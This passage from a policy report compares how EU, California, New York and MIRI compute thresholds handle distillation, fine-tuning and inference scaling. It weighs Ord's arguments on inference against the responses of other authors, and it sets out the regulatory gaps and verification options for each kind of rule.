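The first and third exclusions can make a large difference. Suppose a teacher has 10¹² weights and was trained on 10¹³ tokens, which took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It generates 10¹² tokens of non-public training text, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A student with 10¹⁰ weights then trains on 10¹³ tokens, including this text, which takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The student's official total is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold, although training the teacher took six times the threshold. If the synthetic text is public, the student's total falls to 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

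The Commission excludes the computation used to generate public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell such data apart from other public data. This is reasonable for record-keeping, but the official total can be much lower than the computation that went into the model. The Commission says the list of exclusions may change as technology develops.

Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes another company's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. It could therefore add a great deal of training to a very large model without taking on the provider's duties.

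Computation that a finished model uses to answer customers' questions doesn't count toward the threshold. But Ord points out that the code of practice for the most advanced models still requires developers to take this inference compute into account.

The Commission can change the threshold, but experts disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms achieve the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold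 a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, even though tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to *frontier models*, which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

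SB 53 has no special rule for distillation. The computation used to train the student counts, but nothing in the definition adds the computation used to train the teacher or produce its answers. SB 53 counts less of the computation behind a distilled model than the EU does.

New York's legislature dealt with distillation directly in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these at a compute cost above $5 million. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

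The table compares the EU and California rules with the version that New York's legislature first passed.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Not listed separately |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts under the general rule | Counts | Not listed separately |
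| Distillation | Student's training and private synthetic data count; teacher's training does not | No special rule | Separate $5 million threshold for students |
| Inference after training | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

None of these laws limits how much computation a model may use to answer a question. A developer could increase that computation a thousandfold without bringing the model any closer to a threshold.

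New York's original rule for distillation is easier to apply than a count of FLOP. A regulator only needs to know that the teacher was a frontier model and that the student cost enough to train, and doesn't have to decide how much of the teacher's compute to assign to the student. However, the student in the earlier example might have cost too little to fall under the rule. A training run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP takes about 340,000 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip at half its peak speed, which would cost about $1 million at $3 an hour.

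### An agreement to stop large training runs

MIRI's Technical Governance Team wants countries to agree to stop work on superintelligence until there is a safe way to build it. Ruiloba Portilla summarizes the proposal's three thresholds:

- Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are prohibited.
- Training runs above 10²² FLOP and up to that cap require declaration, approval and oversight.
- Post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP are prohibited.

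*Post-training* refines a model after pre-training and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The separate cap matters because a cap on new pre-training would not stop developers from starting with a powerful existing model.

These limits are far below what leading companies use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Caparelli Piochi in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026. That is well under the EU's threshold but 3.5 times MIRI's cap. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10²⁶ FLOP to post-train its model Grok 4, a thousand times the proposed cap on post-training.

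None of the three thresholds limits inference. The agreement would have inspectors track AI chips and verify how they are used, so they could notice a large amount of inference. But the proposal aims to keep current AI applications available, and it relies on training limits to stop progress. Under the thresholds alone, a government could take a model trained before the agreement and run it on a single problem for as long as it liked.

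### Ord's two arguments

Ord set out two ways in which inference could undermine training thresholds in a February 2025 essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). The first is that a developer can make a model more capable by using more computation when it answers. Ord suggests a rule of thumb, with each quantity measured in factors of ten:

effective training = pre-training + 0.7 × extra inference

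A tenfold increase in inference then gives about the same improvement as five times as much training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would match one trained with 10²⁵ by using about 27 times as much inference. With 10,000 times as much, it would match one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ by this formula, which Ord's example rounds to 10²⁷. Its training compute would still be below every legal threshold.

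The extra inference can be reserved for some of the model's work. The 100-billion-weight example model from earlier sections needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP for a 5,000-token answer. Using 10,000 times as much on each of a hundred important questions would take 10²¹ FLOP in total, which is 1/6,000 of the compute used to train it. Someone who wants help with one weapon or one cyberattack could therefore increase the compute per answer far more than a company serving millions of customers could.

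Extra inference often stops helping after a point, and Ord accepts that a GPT-4-level model might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much. He expected this obstacle to weaken, because OpenAI's o3 had already made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest version of its predecessor. By October 2025 his position was milder. The February essay spoke of "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, but the later report says that inference "complicates" it. The report adds that the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute, so regulators don't necessarily have to abandon thresholds.

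His second argument is that developers can use inference to make better training data. A model can write many proofs or programs, and a developer can check them and train the next model on the best ones. For essays, where nobody can prove which is best, the developer could have models edit several drafts and assess them for originality and mistakes. If the next model can produce equally good work with less computation, it can start another round, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go.

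Inference used in this way counts toward the EU's threshold. But Ord points out that the threshold requires oversight only once a company puts the model on the EU market, so a company could go through many rounds internally, and outsiders might not know how capable its best model had become. California's requirement to report risks from internal use would reveal some of this, but only for models above California's own threshold.

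The EU's exclusion for teacher models also creates a problem when models are trained in sequence. Suppose a developer trains ten models, each from scratch with 10²⁴ FLOP and each after the first on answers from the one before. The ten runs take 10²⁵ FLOP, but the official total for the last model is 10²⁴ FLOP plus the computation used to generate its private training data. The training of the nine earlier models does not count, even though the last model may depend on all of them.

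Nobody knows how far such a series could go. Ord notes that language models might stop improving after a few rounds or need to grow with each one. He adds that no company had visibly succeeded with this method by October 2025. A developer might get around a training threshold this way, but the argument doesn't establish that the resulting model would be dangerous.

### Does DeepSeek-R1 show that thresholds fail?

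Caparelli Piochi argues that developers can already train a model below a compute threshold and use inference to bring it up to the level of the most advanced models, which he calls *threshold decoupling*. For example, DeepSeek-R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with about a third of the training compute that would have triggered the EU's presumption.

The example shows that a model below the threshold can be highly capable, but it is weak evidence that extra inference is the reason. Both models write long chains of thought, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. DeepSeek may have used a better training method or better data. A fairer test would keep R1's weights fixed and vary the length of its reasoning to see when it matched a model trained with more compute.

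Caparelli Piochi's point about safety tests does not depend on this comparison. If evaluators give a model a small inference budget and customers later use a larger one, the tests can miss dangerous capabilities. He proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget available for each call and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. He also wants developers to log full chains of thought for high-risk uses so that auditors can inspect the logs.

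A limit or declaration per call would still leave out much of what an agent does, because a single task can involve hundreds of calls. For example, 300 calls of 50,000 tokens each produce 15 million tokens. Evaluators would need to know the budget for the whole task, including calls to other models.

Caparelli Piochi also writes that the inference compute used by agents can far exceed the compute used to train the underlying model. That is true of a popular system's total use, but a single task would rarely use nearly as much compute as training. Even 1,000 calls of 50,000 tokens each would take the 100-billion-weight model only 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/600,000 of its training compute. Regulators therefore can't detect unusually heavy inference use by waiting for it to exceed training compute.

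### Does training set a ceiling?

In reply to Ord's first argument, Ruiloba Portilla argues that inference can add only so much to a model with a given amount of training. Scores in his benchmark data leveled off, so he concludes that raising them further would require more training and that a cap on training would still limit capabilities. He therefore considers Ord's jump from 10²⁴ to the equivalent of 10²⁷ FLOP less likely, but he doesn't say it can be ignored.

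A ceiling helps a regulator only if it is below the level at which models become dangerous. Ruiloba Portilla's comparison suggests that models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP can match some scores of those trained with 10²⁵ by using more tokens. A trigger at 10²⁵ would then miss some models that perform as well as the ones it covers. A cap at 10²⁴ might be low enough, but someone would have to test how capable the models below it become with large inference budgets.

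The evidence for a ceiling also leaves out the case where Ord's argument is strongest. The benchmark results come from single runs, but someone with one important task could make thousands of attempts and choose the best. Most of the benchmarks test science, mathematics or programming, so they provide little evidence about persuasion or laboratory work. Ruiloba Portilla lists both limitations and recommends that regulators keep measuring how training and inference trade off, so that they can adjust the thresholds.

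He concedes much more to the second argument, calling it a continuing challenge for thresholds. His ceiling doesn't resolve this challenge, because each round changes the weights and can raise the ceiling for the next.

Under MIRI's thresholds, inspectors could catch some of these rounds by adding their compute together. For example, training a model with 10¹¹ weights on 10¹¹ tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the cap on post-training, but two such rounds together would exceed it. If each round counted as a separate run, a developer could repeat the process indefinitely, although each run would still need approval under the lower threshold. Inspectors would also have to decide whether to count the inference that generates the training text, which can take more compute than the training.

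### Limiting only inference

Most proposals to restrict what a system can use while running have come from people considering how to design a single safe system. In 2018, Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy proposed "artificial stupidity", or deliberately limiting an AI system so that it performs a task no better than a person. Their suggestions for making a human-level system safer include restricting its computing power and memory. Bostrom's "stunting", described at the start, has the same purpose.

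Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose limiting memory as well as computing power. The memory limit is important because a cap on computing power alone would let a developer store more results in the weights, and a tight cap on memory would restrict that. But neither limit covers the computation used to choose what goes into the memory, so a developer could spend ten years finding a small set of very useful results and stay within both.

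A rule that counts only inference compute does not limit how much training a model of a given size can receive. Suppose two models each have 10 billion weights. One was trained on 10¹² tokens, using 6 × 10²² FLOP, and the other on 10¹⁴ tokens, using 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both use 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token when they answer, so the rule treats them identically, although the second has had a hundred times as much training and would probably be more capable.

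Such a rule would also miss a model that has learned from a much larger teacher model. If the rule applied only to answers for customers, the teacher could reason for days inside the company, and the student could later give the same conclusions in a few tokens. If the rule also applied to the teacher, it would restrict this kind of data generation but still not limit ordinary training on text.

An inference limit has uses that a training limit lacks. It restricts existing models, including those trained before any agreement, and reduces the number of attempts a system can make at a task. Ord expects stolen weights to become somewhat less valuable as systems rely more on inference, because thieves would still have to pay for the computation to run them. A limit on access to chips would make large-scale use even harder, but might not affect someone who needed only a few answers.

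### Comparing the three kinds of rule

The table compares rules that limit training, inference or both.

| | Training only | Inference only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it misses | Extra computation per answer, including on models that already exist | Results stored in the weights | Computation in imported data or outside systems, unless the rule counts it |
| What inspectors need | Records of chips, training runs and data | Records of every call and of how calls are connected | All of these records |
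| Who bears the burden | Mainly developers of large models | Everyone with a long task | Developers and heavy users |

Training is the easiest of these to check. The European Commission gives a formula that estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. A thousand H100 chips at half their peak speed would take about 23 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and about 234 days to perform 10²⁵. Providers can also estimate the total from the number of weights and training tokens, and Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both estimates so that regulators can compare them.

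Undeclared runs are harder to find. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies identify their largest customers, that regulators keep a list of big computing clusters, and that employees be able to report violations safely. A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute would also deserve investigation. Erben and colleagues doubt that comprehensive checks are feasible without new laws or international agreements. Reinforcement learning may be especially hard to detect. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the machines running it need to exchange updates less often, which makes it easier to spread the work over several sites.

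Inspectors can't verify a limit on inference computation per answer by checking chips alone. The thousand chips that perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days could produce a billion 5,000-token answers with the 100-billion-weight model, or use the same computation to answer only a thousand questions, which would break the limit. Caparelli Piochi suggests that providers sign specifications of the maximum budget and keep logs for auditors. This could work for models that companies run on their own servers, but anyone who downloads open weights can ignore the declared maximum. For open-weight models, he proposes only that developers disclose the maximum.

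Training caps and inference caps also affect ordinary users differently. A training cap prevents people from getting better models but lets them keep using the ones they have. An inference cap immediately affects programmers, mathematicians and anyone else whose work needs long reasoning. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times the normal amount of inference on a hard mathematics problem. The FLOP count would be the same if that inference were used to plan an attack.

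A rule that limits the sum of training and inference compute could miss large gains from inference. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, increasing the compute used for an answer from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ FLOP barely changes the total. But if Ord's rule of thumb is roughly right, the answer could then be as good as one from a model with hundreds of times more training. The sum is still the right quantity for the formal joint limit, which concerns what any program could do from scratch.

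A regulator could instead set separate limits on training and on inference per task, or use a formula that gives inference more weight. Under Ord's formula, a limit equivalent to 10²⁵ FLOP of training would allow a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to use 27 times a standard amount of inference, and a model trained with 10²³ FLOP to use about 720 times the standard amount. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* supports counting inference when measuring performance, because developers can substitute it for training. However, the rate of substitution varies between tasks and changes as methods improve, so any fixed formula would be wrong for many uses.

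Ord objects to including inference in a threshold mainly because regulators would have to judge how people use a model as well as the model itself. As a simpler compromise, he suggests that the rules cover all models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, and those above a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, if their post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. This would cover a model like DeepSeek-R1 without anyone having to count the tokens in its answers. The boundary would be less clear, though, because regulators would have to decide which kinds of post-training qualify.

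Another option is to use training compute only to choose which models to examine, then test them with large inference budgets and base any restrictions on the results. The EU can already designate models by their capabilities, so it could take this approach under the existing Act. According to Ord, California could not do so under SB 53, because the law ties its coverage to training compute.
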